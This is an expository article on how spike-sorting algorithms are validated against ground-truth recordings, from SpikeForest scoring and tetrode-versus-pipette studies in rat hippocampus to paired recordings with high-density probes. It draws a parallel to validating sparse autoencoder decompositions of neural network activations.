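# Ground-truth benchmarking of spike sorting and what it teaches about validating decompositions

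## How mixed signals are separated and scored against known answers

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called action potentials, or spikes. Neuroscientists record them by placing an electrode in the tissue between the cells, where it picks up spikes from many neurons at once. Spike sorting separates this mixed recording into spike trains, each a list of one neuron's firing times. Any later claim about a single neuron, such as that it responded to a face or fired in step with its neighbour, depends on that separation.

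Spike sorting is easy to get wrong and hard to check. A sorter is a spike sorting algorithm, with or without human correction of its output. It returns a set of units, each a group of spikes attributed to one neuron, but that attribution may be wrong. Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting*, ran six sorters on the same 15 minutes of recording from a mouse brain, made with a Neuropixels probe (a silicon needle with several hundred recording sites). The sorters returned between 187 and 628 units each, about 2,000 in all. Only 33 units appeared in all six outputs, even though a half match between spike trains counted as agreement. A low count need not be a mistake, since a sorter with strict criteria may leave out faint neurons, but we can't tell from the recording alone which output to believe.

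Researchers therefore want ground-truth recordings, in which they know the spike times of at least one neuron independently of the sorter. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now face a similar difficulty. They use sparse autoencoders to break a network's internal activity into components, but they also can't directly observe the components they hope to recover.

### What an extracellular electrode picks up

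During a spike, ions cross the neuron's membrane, and the resulting current in the surrounding fluid slightly shifts the voltage there. An electrode outside the cells measures the sum of these shifts at its location, and each shift shrinks quickly with distance from the neuron. According to the models in *Contribution of the Axon Initial Segment to Action Potentials Recorded Extracellularly*, the cell body and the first stretch of the axon act at the start of a spike as a current dipole (a source and a sink side by side), whose potential falls with the square of the distance. The experiments in *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings* yielded large spikes only from neurons less than 50 µm from the nearest electrode, which fits this rapid decline.

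In rat cortex, roughly a hundred neurons lie within 50 µm of an electrode's axis, and roughly a thousand lie within 140 µm, about the farthest distance at which their spikes can be detected. Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*, put the typical baseline noise at about 10 µV, so the spikes of more distant neurons merge into a background in which no one can pick out individual neurons.

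At a single recording site, two neurons of the same type at the same distance produce nearly the same waveform. Several sites close together help tell them apart, because each neuron produces its own pattern of large and small deflections across the channels. The average of that pattern over a unit's spikes is the unit's template. Dense probes, with electrodes 5 to 25 µm apart, give more detailed templates, but each neuron's signal then appears on many electrodes, mixed with signals from many other neurons.

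### From voltage to spike trains

*Opening the black box toward a modular approach to spike sorting* (Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence of steps that nearly all current sorters follow: preprocessing, spike detection, feature extraction, clustering and template matching. *A spike sorting toolbox for up to thousands of electrodes* (Yger, Spampinato and colleagues, 2018) presents a convenient example, SpyKING CIRCUS, which was built for large electrode arrays.

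Preprocessing starts with a band-pass filter, which removes local field potentials, slow voltage waves that are often larger than the spikes. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* gives 300 to 6,000 Hz as the usual band. Many pipelines then subtract the signal that all channels share. Another step, whitening, removes the correlations between the noise on neighbouring electrodes. Yger and colleagues estimate those correlations from up to 20 seconds of recording in which no channel shows a spike.

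To detect spikes, the sorter marks each moment when the voltage on an electrode reaches a local minimum below a threshold, because spikes recorded outside the cell usually point downwards. Yger and colleagues set the threshold at six times the channel's median absolute deviation, a measure of noise that a few large spikes barely affect. For Gaussian noise, this is about four standard deviations. Pure noise sampled 20,000 times a second would still cross this threshold up to once every two seconds on each electrode, so some detected events are not spikes.

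The sorter cuts out a snippet of the voltage recorded by nearby electrodes around each detected event. Each snippet contains hundreds of numbers or more, which is too many for reliable clustering, so principal component analysis reduces it to a few, usually five, that preserve most of the variation between snippets. These few numbers are called features, a word that has a different meaning in the study of artificial networks, discussed below.

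Snippets from one neuron should form a dense cloud in the space of features, and clustering looks for these clouds. SpyKING CIRCUS first groups the snippets by the electrode on which they peak, so that each group contains snippets from few neurons. Within a group, it computes each snippet's average distance to its 100 nearest neighbours, which is small in a dense region, and its distance to the nearest snippet in a denser region. At the centre of a cloud, the first distance is small and the second is large. The algorithm selects up to ten such centres per electrode, assigns every other snippet to the same cloud as its nearest denser neighbour, and derives a template from each cloud.

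Older sorters stopped after clustering, which loses spikes that overlap. When two neighbouring neurons fire within the same millisecond, their waveforms add up, and the summed snippet lands far from both neurons' clusters. Template matching recovers both spikes by going back to the voltage trace. At each pass, the algorithm finds the template most similar to a stretch of the trace, scales it to fit, accepts the match if the scaling factor is reasonably close to 1, and subtracts the fitted waveform. It repeats this on what remains until nothing more fits, so it extracts overlapping spikes one after the other. To allow for changes in the shape of a neuron's spikes, Yger and colleagues give each template a second waveform, which captures the largest variation around the average.

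Garcia and colleagues point out that modern sorters use the peaks found at detection only to build templates and take the final spike times from template matching, so a spike missed at detection may do little harm. Franke, Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2015), in *Bayes optimal template matching for spike sorting*, divide spike sorting into three problems: detecting spikes, estimating how many neurons there are and what their templates look like, and assigning each spike to a neuron. Once the templates are known, template matching handles detection and assignment together, so the most dangerous errors are those made in estimating the neurons and their templates. If a cloud contains the spikes of two neurons, its average is not a correct template for either, and the matching step will apply it to both.

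Sorters also tend to split one neuron's spikes into several units, so most pipelines end with a round of merging. Yger and colleagues automate this step by joining two units if their templates are alike and their spike trains almost never fire at the same instant. The second condition relies on the refractory period, the few milliseconds after a spike in which the same neuron cannot fire again. They warn that once the relative timing of two units has guided the merging, it can no longer be used to check the result.

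### Two sums with unknown parts

Template matching presupposes a definite model of the recording. Leaving aside the second waveform, it says that

$$s(t) = \sum_{j}\sum_{i} a_{ij}\, w_j(t - t_{ij}) + e(t).$$

Here $s(t)$ is the voltage on all electrodes at time $t$, $w_j$ is the template of neuron $j$, $t_{ij}$ is the time of its $i$-th spike, $a_{ij}$ is the size of that spike relative to the template, and $e(t)$ is noise. The recording is a sum of templates, each placed at the times when its neuron fired.

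Now take an artificial network. For any given input, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers, its activation vector $x$. On a widely used hypothesis, the network represents each property of the input as a direction in the space of these vectors. The properties are its features, and the vector is then

$$x = \sum_{k} c_k\, d_k + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, $c_k$ is its strength on this input (zero for most features most of the time), $b$ is a constant offset and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features fail to account for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from this equation without the last term, which they can leave out because they make the data themselves. Nobody has that privilege with a real network.

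A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to reconstruct such vectors. Its encoder turns $x$ into a long list of latent activations, nearly all zero, and its decoder approximates $x$ by adding up one learned direction for each active latent. Training reduces the squared reconstruction error, while a penalty or a fixed cap keeps the number of active latents small. Researchers hope that each latent will represent one feature.

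The two equations are closely related, with templates corresponding to directions, spike sizes to feature strengths, and units to latents. The methods differ because a sorter must also find when each template occurs, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder treats every activation vector separately. In both cases, the experimenter has only the left side of the equation and must infer both the sources and how they mix. Ardelean and Portase (2025), in *A Study of Deep Clustering in Spike Sorting*, repeat the usual comparison with a cocktail party, where a listener tries to follow one speaker in a noisy room. The sorter's task is a little harder than the listener's, since a party guest knows what speech sounds like and can often see who is talking.

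A wrong decomposition can reproduce the data perfectly, so checking how well the sum fits the data is not enough. If a sorter splits one neuron into two with identical templates and gives each half of the spikes, the sum does not change. The same happens with activation vectors if two latents have the same direction and are active at different times. Merging two neurons with similar templates does change the sum, but only by the difference between the templates, and if that difference is smaller than the noise, it will hardly show in the residual. For neurons, the refractory period offers some evidence that is independent of the fit.

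### Three sources of known answers

Ground truth for spike sorting comes in three kinds. One is the paired recording, in which a second electrode inside or touching one neuron records that neuron's spikes while the extracellular probe records the combined signal from all the neurons nearby. The tissue, noise and spikes are all real, but the work is slow and normally yields only one known neuron per recording.

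To make a hybrid recording, the experimenter adds spikes with known times to a real extracellular recording. The background is real, but the added spikes may vary less in size and shape than natural ones and coincide less often with the spikes of other cells.

A simulated recording is entirely artificial, so every spike and its source are known. It can contain hundreds of neurons, but its value as a test depends on how faithfully the simulator imitates tissue and noise.

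Internal quality metrics are scores computed from the sorting and its data alone, but testing whether they reflect the sorting's true accuracy requires ground truth.

### How SpikeForest scores a sorter

A known spike train still needs a rule for comparing it with the sorter's output. The rule used most in what follows belongs to SpikeForest, the public benchmark of Magland and colleagues. Take a ground-truth unit, that is, a real or artificial neuron with known spike times, and one sorted unit. A true spike counts as matched if the sorted unit has a spike within 1 ms of it. Let $N$ be the number of true spikes, $M$ the number of sorted spikes and $n$ the number of matches. The sorter has then missed $N - n$ spikes and produced $M - n$ false positives, and the three scores are

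$$\text{precision} = \frac{n}{M}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{n}{N}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n}{n + (N-n) + (M-n)} = \frac{n}{N + M - n}.$$

Precision is the share of the unit's spikes that belong to the neuron, and recall is the share of the neuron's spikes that the unit contains. Accuracy is the number of matches divided by the sum of matches, misses and false positives, so it can't exceed either precision or recall.

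The 1 ms window is short enough that one sorted spike cannot match two spikes from the same neuron, because the refractory period keeps them further apart. If two sorted spikes fall near one true spike, only one counts as a match and the other is a false positive. Magland and colleagues report that the results depend little on the exact width, and Buccino and colleagues use 0.4 ms for a score of the same form. Few matches occur by chance at ordinary firing rates. A randomly placed spike has a probability of about 0.02 of falling within 1 ms of a spike from a neuron that fires ten times a second.

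A sorter returns many units, so scoring also requires choosing which unit to compare with each neuron. SpikeForest matches each ground-truth neuron to the sorted unit with the highest accuracy, and the three scores for that pair become the neuron's scores. The benchmark then averages over neurons, giving each one equal weight regardless of how often it fires. Because no method can recover spikes lost in noise, the main accuracy averages include only neurons above a chosen signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the peak size of the template divided by the noise on the channel where the peak occurs.

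Suppose a neuron fired 1,000 times, and the sorter's best-matching unit contains 1,100 spikes, 900 of which match true ones. The sorter has missed 100 spikes and added 200 false ones. Precision is 900/1,100, or 0.82, recall is 900/1,000, or 0.90, and accuracy is 900/1,200, or 0.75. Accuracy is lower than the other two because it counts both missed and false spikes as errors.

In practice, errors are often more structured than this. In a split, for example, the sorter divides one neuron's spikes among several units. If the sorter finds all 1,000 spikes with no false positives but puts 600 in one unit and 400 in another, the larger unit is the best match, with a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.6. The 400 spikes in the smaller unit count as missed, even though the sorter found them. A person who noticed the split could merge the two units and get a perfect result.

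A merge puts the spikes of several neurons into one unit. If two neurons fire 1,000 times each and all 2,000 spikes end up together, each neuron has a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.5. A merge is usually the worse error to leave uncorrected, because undoing it means sorting the spikes again, and until then the unit will show the responses of two different cells. Magland and colleagues note that low precision can create illusory correlations between units, or between a unit and a stimulus.

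The matching rule affects how much a merge lowers the average score. Under SpikeForest's rule, both neurons can be matched to the same merged unit, and each scores 0.5. *How Do Spike Collisions Affect Spike Sorting Performance?* instead pairs neurons and units one to one using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching procedure, so only one of the two neurons can be matched to the merged unit. If no other unit contains any of the second neuron's spikes, that neuron scores zero, and the pair's average drops from 0.5 to 0.25 even though the sorting is the same.

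The scores by themselves also don't identify the error. A sorter that missed 400 faint spikes would get the same precision and recall as the one that split the neuron, and a unit half of whose spikes were noise would score the same as the merge. Distinguishing these errors requires the full table of matches between every known neuron and every sorted unit, which Magland and colleagues said in 2020 they still planned to add.

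The SpikeForest scores do not reflect spurious units, those that correspond to no neuron in the recording, because they are based only on the best match for each known neuron. There can be many such units. Buccino and colleagues found that on a simulated recording of 250 neurons, Kilosort2, a popular sorter, detected 245 well but also returned 147 false positive units. These could not have been identified from a paired recording, because a unit that does not match the one known neuron may be another neuron that the second electrode was not recording from.

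## Tetrodes checked against intracellular electrodes in rat hippocampus

In the late 1990s most laboratories still sorted spikes by hand and had little idea how often they made mistakes. Harris, Henze and colleagues measured those errors in the hippocampus of anaesthetised rats in *Accuracy of Tetrode Spike Separation* (2000). They made paired recordings with a tetrode and a glass pipette electrode inside one nearby neuron. A tetrode is a bundle of four fine wires that pick up the same spikes from slightly different positions.

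### A precedent in the locust

Wehr, Pezaris and Sahani had published a similar test a year earlier, in *Simultaneous paired intracellular and tetrode recordings* (1999). A version of it in Wehr's doctoral thesis, *Oscillatory sequences of firing in the locust olfactory system* (1999), starts from an objection to synthetic recordings. Building one requires assumptions about how the signals of neighbouring cells add up, how the noise behaves and how much a neuron's spikes vary. If a sorter relies on the same assumptions, testing it on synthetic data cannot show that they are false.

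The team worked in the optic lobe of the locust, where some neurons are so large that a tetrode up to 100 µm away picks up their spikes. They recorded from seven animals, 28 times with a pipette in one neuron and 6 times with pipettes in two neurons at once. *Latent Variable Models for Neural Data Analysis* (Sahani, 1999) describes the two stages of their sorter. The first learns the clusters and treats overlapping spikes as outliers, and the second goes back to the voltage trace to resolve the overlaps.

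In the recording that Wehr uses as his main example, the first stage produced a cluster of 862 spikes for one impaled neuron, of which 831 were correct, and a cluster of 190 for the other, of which 183 were correct. Both clusters were about 96% pure, and only 3 spikes from the first neuron and 10 from the second ended up in other clusters. These figures overstate the sorter's performance, because the first stage deliberately left out the hard cases. The pipette recorded 1,052 spikes from the first neuron, and the first stage left over 200 of them unassigned. In a trial run of the second stage, the sorter found 999 of the 1,052 and added 124 false ones, for a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85. Wehr considered that run preliminary because the team had not yet managed to whiten the signal properly.

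The double impalements also allowed a direct test of template matching's assumption that overlapping waveforms add linearly. The team aligned each impaled neuron's average waveform to the time it actually fired, added the two waveforms, and compared the sum with the recorded voltage in 88 overlaps. If the assumption holds, a plot of recorded against predicted voltage should have a slope of 1. On the channel that Wehr shows, the slope was 1.025.

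### Six data sets and nine operators

Harris and colleagues recorded 33 neurons in 30 rats but analysed only six data sets from three of the neurons. They chose data sets that covered a range of difficulty and had enough spikes for reliable error rates, which excluded neurons that fired only a few spikes. Four of the six data sets come from a single neuron, recorded under different conditions of spike size and bursting. The error rates therefore describe a few selected cases in anaesthetised animals, not an average for the hippocampus.

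Principal component analysis reduced each detected spike to three numbers per wire, or twelve in all. Nine human operators then sorted the spikes, though not every operator sorted every set. Their program plotted any two of the twelve numbers against each other. The operator drew a polygon around a cloud of points, switched to another pair of numbers and adjusted the boundary. The program also showed the waveforms and relative timing of the spikes in each cluster.

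A spike in the operator's cluster counted as correct if it fell within 0.25 ms of the time predicted from the pipette. Harris and colleagues reported the false positive rate (one minus precision) and the rate of missed spikes (one minus recall). The table below gives the operators' average error rates and those of an automatic clustering program whose output a person then corrected.

| Data set | Neuron | Spike size (µV) | Spikes | Operators' mean: false positives / missed | Automatic clustering with human merging: false positives / missed |
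|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 50 | 1,952 | 10.8% / 16.7% | 8.0% / 5.9% |
| 2 | Second | 76 | 2,462 | 9.2% / 11.5% | 0.2% / 5.3% |
| 3 | Third | 117 | 690 | 0.7% / 7.6% | 0.0% / 3.5% |
| 4 | Third, bursting | 68 | 1,682 | 11.7% / 16.2% | 1.4% / 5.9% |
| 5 | Third | 71 | 1,420 | 0.8% / 17.5% | 0.2% / 4.0% |
| 6 | Third | 59 | 1,010 | 4.4% / 21.9% | 4.3% / 7.5% |

Harris and colleagues report that the operators' errors were typically 0 to 30%, and those of the corrected automatic clustering 0 to 8%. The operators had the fewest false positives when the spikes were large, and they usually missed more spikes than they wrongly included.

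Individual operators differed far more than the averages suggest. On data set 1, operator X drew a generous boundary and missed only 1.9% of the neuron's spikes, but 31.2% of the spikes in the unit came from other cells. Operator R was more cautious, with 7.3% false positives and 27.0% of the neuron's spikes missed. Their accuracies were nearly equal, at 0.68 and 0.69, although their units were very different. The same people tended to be generous or cautious across several data sets, so part of what a laboratory reported about its neurons depended on who did the sorting.

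The averages also leave out the two worst results. On data set 4, operator C missed 67.3% of the spikes. The neuron was firing in bursts, which are rapid series of spikes that get progressively smaller, and the operator had put the early and late spikes into separate clusters. Precision does not reveal this split, since only 2.3% of the matched cluster's spikes were false. Harris and colleagues excluded the case from the mean. Including it would raise the average share of missed spikes on that set from 16.2% to about 22.7%. On data set 6, operator G failed to identify the neuron, so the average includes no result from that operator.

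### The best ellipsoid error rate

When an operator misses a quarter of a neuron's spikes, the boundary may be in the wrong place, or the spikes may be so mixed up with those of other neurons that no boundary would have done much better. To distinguish these cases, Harris and colleagues estimated the lowest error any sorter could reach with the same twelve numbers. They called this estimate the best ellipsoid error rate.

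The method is supervised, meaning that it uses the correct answers from the pipette, which no ordinary sorter has. A small neural network receives the features $x_1, \dots, x_{12}$ of a spike, together with all 78 products of two features (squares included), and computes

$$y(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i} u_i x_i + \sum_{i \le j} q_{ij}\, x_i x_j\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $b$, $u_i$ and $q_{ij}$ so that $y$ is close to 1 for spikes of the impaled neuron and close to 0 for all others. Because the expression in brackets is quadratic, the boundary between the two groups is an ellipsoid in the twelve-dimensional space.

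There is no single best ellipsoid, because a larger one catches more true spikes and more false ones. The network therefore minimises a weighted average of the two error rates,

$$C_\lambda = \lambda\, E_{\text{false positive}} + (1-\lambda)\, E_{\text{missed}},$$

in which $\lambda$, the "conservatism" parameter, sets how much false positives matter. Each value of $\lambda$ gives one pair of error rates, and as $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1 these pairs trace a curve. To make sure that the network had not simply memorised the answers, Harris and colleagues trained it on the even-numbered spikes and tested it on the odd-numbered ones, then did the reverse. The gap between the two resulting curves indicates how precise the estimate is.

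An operator's two error rates can be plotted as a point on the same graph. If the point lies well above the curve, the features contained information that the operator failed to use. If it lies on the curve, no ellipsoid would have done better, and any improvement would probably require better features or a better electrode. This conclusion is less certain than the one about points above the curve, because the ideal boundary may not be an ellipsoid. Even between perfectly ellipsoidal clouds, it generally consists of several quadratic pieces, so the lowest achievable error rates may lie somewhat below the curve.

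Every operator did worse than the network's curve for all three components per wire. The operators had all twelve numbers, as well as the waveforms and the spike timing, but their errors were similar to those the network reached with only four numbers, either the height of the spike on each wire or the first component on each wire. They came closest to the three-component curve when the neuron's spikes were large and it didn't burst.

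The same estimate can compare electrodes without involving an operator. Many laboratories still recorded with single wires, so Harris and colleagues computed the curve for each wire of the tetrode separately. Even the best wire typically had about twice the errors of the full tetrode. On the worst wire, both error rates exceeded 50%. This limit lies in the data, so more careful sorting of a single-wire recording could not have removed it.

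### Why the operators misplaced their boundaries

Harris and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring how far the misclassified spikes lay from the centre of the neuron's cloud. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales ordinary distance by the cloud's spread in each direction. If a boundary follows the shape of the cloud, every spike inside it is closer to the centre than every spike outside, so false positives, which lie inside, should be closer than missed spikes, which lie outside.

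In a scatter plot that operator K had used on data set 1, the errors formed a shell around the correctly identified spikes, with the missed spikes furthest out. It looked as if K could only have reduced one kind of error by increasing the other. But in the full twelve-dimensional space, the false positives were on average further from the centre than the missed spikes. Harris and colleagues found the same reversal in 46 of 48 sorting sessions.

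An operator sees two dimensions at a time, so a foreign spike can lie in the middle of the cloud in one plot and be far away along an axis the operator never looks at. Many of the false positives stood out in the third component of each wire, which the operators rarely looked at because the neurons don't form separate clouds there.

An operator also can't solve the problem just by cutting in more views. Suppose the operator draws a boundary that keeps 95% of the neuron's spikes in each of six plots, which together cover the twelve dimensions. If a spike's deviations in the six plots are independent, only $0.95^6$, or about 74%, of the neuron's spikes survive all six cuts. A single ellipsoid in the full space can keep 95%.

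Unlike a person, a program can easily work in twelve dimensions. Harris and colleagues tried AutoClass, a general-purpose program that models data as a mixture of multivariate normal distributions and has no built-in information about neurons. It tended to divide the spikes into too many clusters. On data set 4 it produced nine clusters, three of which held spikes from the one bursting neuron, and a person merged those three after examining the relative timing of their spikes. On data set 6 the person also had to split a cluster that had two peaks.

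After these corrections, the errors were close to the best ellipsoid curve on all six data sets. Harris and colleagues write that the combination of program and person beat every operator on every set. This is fair for five of the sets but not quite true of data set 3, the easiest, where operator H had 1.4% false positives and 1.3% missed, against 0.0% and 3.5% for the combination, which gives H slightly higher accuracy. The results depended on both the program and the person, since AutoClass on its own had split the bursting neuron much as operator C did.

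### Similar waveforms, bursts and ripples

Some errors would remain even with perfect boundaries, and the recordings suggest several biological reasons. One is that neighbouring neurons can produce similar spikes. The neuron in data set 2 had a neighbour whose spikes had almost the same relative heights on all four wires, so the two clouds overlapped in any plot of spike height. But the neighbour's spike began with a larger positive deflection and ended with a smaller one, and the second principal component separated the two cells. Harris and colleagues attributed this difference in shape to where the electrode sat along each cell's length. In another recording, a probe with six sites in a row picked up clearly different waveforms from what appeared to be a single neuron.

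Another reason is variation among the spikes of one neuron. For the non-bursting cell in data set 1, about 98% of the spikes followed a normal distribution around the average, and background activity alone predicted the shape of the cloud well. The most extreme outliers seemed to be spikes that overlapped with another cell's. Background activity could not explain the shape of the cloud during bursts. Harris and colleagues triggered bursts artificially with 40 ms pulses of current through the pipette, and the neuron fired at about 200 spikes per second within each pulse. Successive spikes shrank on all four wires together, which elongated the cloud. The locust recordings had shown a milder form of this effect. When Wehr separated a neuron's own variation from the noise, the largest part of that variation was a change in spike size.

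Errors were worst when many neurons fired together. Large groups of hippocampal neurons occasionally fire almost at once, accompanied by a fast oscillation called a ripple, which averaged about 120 Hz in these anaesthetised animals. For the neuron in data set 1, the operators' errors during ripples rose to as much as 50%. The best ellipsoid curve also rose, and even with all twelve features, the combined errors could exceed 20 to 30%, four or five times the usual level for that cell. Much of this loss therefore came from limits in the data and could not have been recovered by redrawing ellipsoidal boundaries.

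The neuron's average filtered waveform was nearly the same during ripples as outside them, but the variation around the average doubled, as expected if spikes from other neurons overlapped with the neuron's own at random. This is evidence against the oscillation itself having distorted the spikes.

False positives increased more than missed spikes, and Harris and colleagues suspected that normally silent neurons were the cause. They estimated that a tetrode in this layer of the hippocampus could pick up sortable spikes from more than 100 neurons, yet researchers typically found fewer than ten. Most of the others hardly ever fire. When a ripple makes them fire, they produce too few spikes to form their own clouds, and the operator assigns those spikes to the units of more active neighbours.

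An overall error rate does not show this, because a unit may be 90% pure across a whole recording but far less pure during the ripples, the very periods that interest researchers studying how neurons cooperate. Harris and colleagues expected the problem to be worse in the neocortex, where neighbouring neurons often respond to the same stimulus at the same time, but they did not test this.

### An autocorrelogram that looked clean

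Operators could check a finished unit against the refractory period with an autocorrelogram, a histogram of the delays between all pairs of spikes in the unit. For a pure unit, the histogram should be empty around zero.

In operator G's unit on data set 4, 43.4% of the spikes came from other neurons. Its autocorrelogram contained some spikes at delays below 2 ms, but the centre looked almost empty next to the tall peaks on either side. Anyone judging by eye would have seen a refractory period and concluded that the unit was mostly one cell.

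To see what went wrong, it helps to turn the counts into rates. Divide the count in each bin by the number of spikes $N$ and the width of the bin $\Delta$:

$$A(\tau) = \frac{\text{count}(\tau)}{N\,\Delta}.$$

$A$ is the unit's firing rate, in spikes per second, at a delay $\tau$ after one of its own spikes. At long delays the earlier spike no longer affects firing, and $A$ settles at the unit's ordinary firing rate. At the centre, within the refractory period, only contaminating spikes contribute to $A$.

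The peaks arise because a spike in a burst is followed closely by another, at a nearly fixed delay. Their height is roughly the probability that a spike has a successor in the same burst, divided by the spread of the delays within bursts. That spread is less than a millisecond, so the peaks can be very high. If half of all spikes have such a successor, even delays that vary over a full millisecond give a height of about 0.5/0.001, or 500 spikes per second.

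Harris and colleagues checked this reasoning by simulating an hour of spikes from two independent bursting neurons and putting all the spikes into one unit. Each neuron fired 2.5 times a second, with a refractory period of 3 ms. At long delays the autocorrelogram settles at the combined rate of 5 spikes per second. Just after one neuron spikes, only the other can fire, so the centre should be at 2.5, and in the simulation it was about half the long-delay level. A centre of 2.5 looks negligible beside a burst peak of 500, since it is only 0.5% of the peak, but it is 50% of the long-delay level, which correctly shows that the unit is an even mixture of two cells.

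The right comparison is therefore the height at long delays, which reflects how often the unit fires and not how strongly its neurons burst. Researchers later turned this comparison into formulas that estimate contamination from refractory violations, and other benchmarks have tested how well the formulas work.

Even the right comparison needs enough spikes. If a unit with 1,000 spikes fires once a second and is an even mixture of two independent neurons, the chance that a given spike is followed within 2 ms by one from the other neuron is about 0.5 × 0.002, or one in a thousand. The whole recording should then contain about one violation, and could easily contain none. The comparison also fails if the merged neurons rarely fire together. Many hippocampal neurons are active only when the animal is in a particular place. Two neurons with separate places almost never fire within 2 ms of each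 other, so a unit that merges them can have an autocorrelogram with an empty centre however long the recording lasts.

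## Paired recordings with high-density probes

The error rates from rat hippocampus apply to tetrodes. When silicon probes with dozens or hundreds of sites came into use, developers tested new sorters mostly on hybrid recordings, because hardly any paired recordings existed for such probes. Between 2016 and 2018, experimenters produced four sets of paired recordings, three from rat and mouse cortex and one from mouse retina.

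### Bringing two instruments to one neuron

The main difficulty with paired recording in the cortex is getting the pipette close to the probe without hitting it. The probe rarely picks up a neuron more than 100 µm away, the experimenter can't see either tip once it is in the tissue, and a collision ruins the attempt.

In *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings* (2016), Neto, Lopes and colleagues aligned the tips of the probe and the pipette before inserting them into the brain. They mounted the two on motorised arms on either side of an anaesthetised rat's head, brought each tip in turn to the crosshair of a microscope just above the brain, and set its coordinates to zero. The motor readings then gave the distance between the tips, with an error of less than 30 µm after 3 mm of travel. They inserted the probe first, then lowered the pipette until its electrical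 resistance rose, a sign that it was touching a cell membrane. Slight suction held the cell against the tip. In this method, called juxtacellular or loose-patch recording, the pipette doesn't break into the neuron but can still pick up spikes of several millivolts.

The same laboratory later rebuilt the rig in London for Neuropixels probes with 384 channels. The software used the line of the inserted probe and the angle of the pipette to calculate where the pipette had to enter the brain to reach a chosen electrode. The tips met to within about 7 µm in air, but the aim was worse inside the brain. Even among the 21 neurons that gave a clear spike on the probe, only 15 had their largest spike within five channels of the predicted one, a distance of up to about 60 µm.

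Allen, Moore-Kochlacs and colleagues (2018), in *Automated in vivo patch-clamp evaluation of extracellular multielectrode array spike recording capability*, had a robot search for neurons in the visual cortex of mice, most of them anaesthetised. The robot moved the pipette forward in 2 µm steps and tested its resistance with small voltage pulses. Several early attempts ended in collisions, and the team noticed that the probe picked up the pulses just before each one. They raised the pulses from 10 to 100 mV, which made them detectable from 150 to 200 µm away, and used them to locate the pipette. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the position of the pipette tip, $\mathbf{r}_i$ that of electrode $i$ and $A_i$ the size of the pulse on that electrode, their model says that

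$$A_i \approx \frac{k}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{p} \rVert} + c.$$

The tip acts as a single point source, so its signal falls inversely with distance, whereas the signal from a neuron's dipole falls inversely with the square of distance. The constant $k$ sets the strength of the pulse, and $c$ accounts for noise that remains at any distance. The spacing of the electrodes is known, so fitting the model gives $\mathbf{p}$ in micrometres. The team could check the result in two brains by staining the tissue. The estimated distances from the probe to the neurons were 40 and 55 µm, compared with about 40 and 75 µm in the stained tissue.

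Before they had the model, Allen and colleagues made 35 recordings and had 13 collisions. With it they made 16 recordings in 27 trials and had one collision, which happened before they began consulting the model regularly. But better navigation didn't produce larger spikes. The probe recorded spikes above 50 µV from 9 of the first 35 neurons and from 3 of the later 16.

The retina is more accessible. Yger and colleagues laid isolated mouse retinas on a flat array of 252 electrodes, 30 µm apart, with the ganglion cells (the neurons that carry the eye's signals to the brain) facing the electrodes. They could see the cells through a microscope, and they used a mutant strain in which the pipette passes more easily through the layer of light-sensitive cells. They recorded 16 or 18 neurons from 14 retinas (the paper gives both counts).

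### Which neurons the probe picked up

In the cortex, holding a neuron with the pipette did not guarantee that the probe would detect it.

| Recordings | Electrodes | Neurons held | Distance from probe | Spikes on the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neto and colleagues, rat | 32 or 128 | 23 | under 200 µm | 7 to 416 µV for neurons up to 180 µm away |
| Neuropixels recordings, rat | 384 | 43 | 10 to 144 µm | clear average waveform from 21 neurons |
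| Allen and colleagues, mouse | 64 to 256 | 51 | about 15 to 50 µm when the model guided the pipette | above 15 µV from 29 neurons, above 50 µV from 12 |

A "clear average waveform" is a weak standard. To compute the average, the experimenter averages short segments of the probe's voltage, one around each spike that the pipette recorded. Averaging $N$ segments divides independent noise by $\sqrt{N}$, so averaging 2,500 reduces 10 µV of noise to 0.2 µV. The average can therefore show a clear waveform even when every individual spike is too small to distinguish from noise. Of the 21 neurons with a clear waveform on the Neuropixels probe, only 9 had more than half of their spikes cross an ordinary detection threshold on the nearest electrode.

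Neto and colleagues found that distance was the main influence on spike size. All the neurons less than 60 µm from the probe gave very strong signals. At around 100 µm, spikes ranged from about 7 to 60 µV, and no neuron beyond 91 µm produced one above 50 µV. They also ran a detection program, SpikeDetekt, on the probe's signal. It found 35 of 150 spikes from a neuron about 90 µm away. For another neuron with a larger waveform, it reported 386 events at the times of 348 true spikes. The surplus came from other cells that fired within the same millisecond, so even when a program seems to detect all of a neuron's spikes, some of those detections may come from neighbouring cells.

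The Neuropixels recordings fit this pattern less well. According to the motor readings, at least a dozen neurons within 60 µm of the probe gave little or no signal, while three neurons between 60 and 100 µm away gave spikes above 200 µV. Some of the missing signals were probably due to a bent probe or a misaligned pipette. The London team excluded sessions in which that seemed likely, along with neurons that had too few spikes to average. This left seven candidates for "dark neurons", which fire close to a probe without producing a visible signal on it.

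Cell type may be part of the explanation. Five of the 21 visible neurons had the brief spikes typical of inhibitory cells. Their median spike was about 13 µV, against 64 µV for the excitatory cells, although the two groups were at similar distances. Five neurons are not enough to show that the difference is general, but if it is, any benchmark that accepts only large spikes will contain too few inhibitory neurons.

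### Twelve recordings out of 51

Allen and colleagues restricted their detailed analysis to the 12 neurons whose average spikes were above 50 µV, at least five times the noise. This was reasonable because they wanted to measure how spikes change shape, and needed spikes large enough to measure. But it excluded 39 neurons, three quarters of those they had patched, including 22 whose spikes were below 15 µV. Their results describe neurons that the probe recorded well, and the problems they found are probably worse among the excluded neurons.

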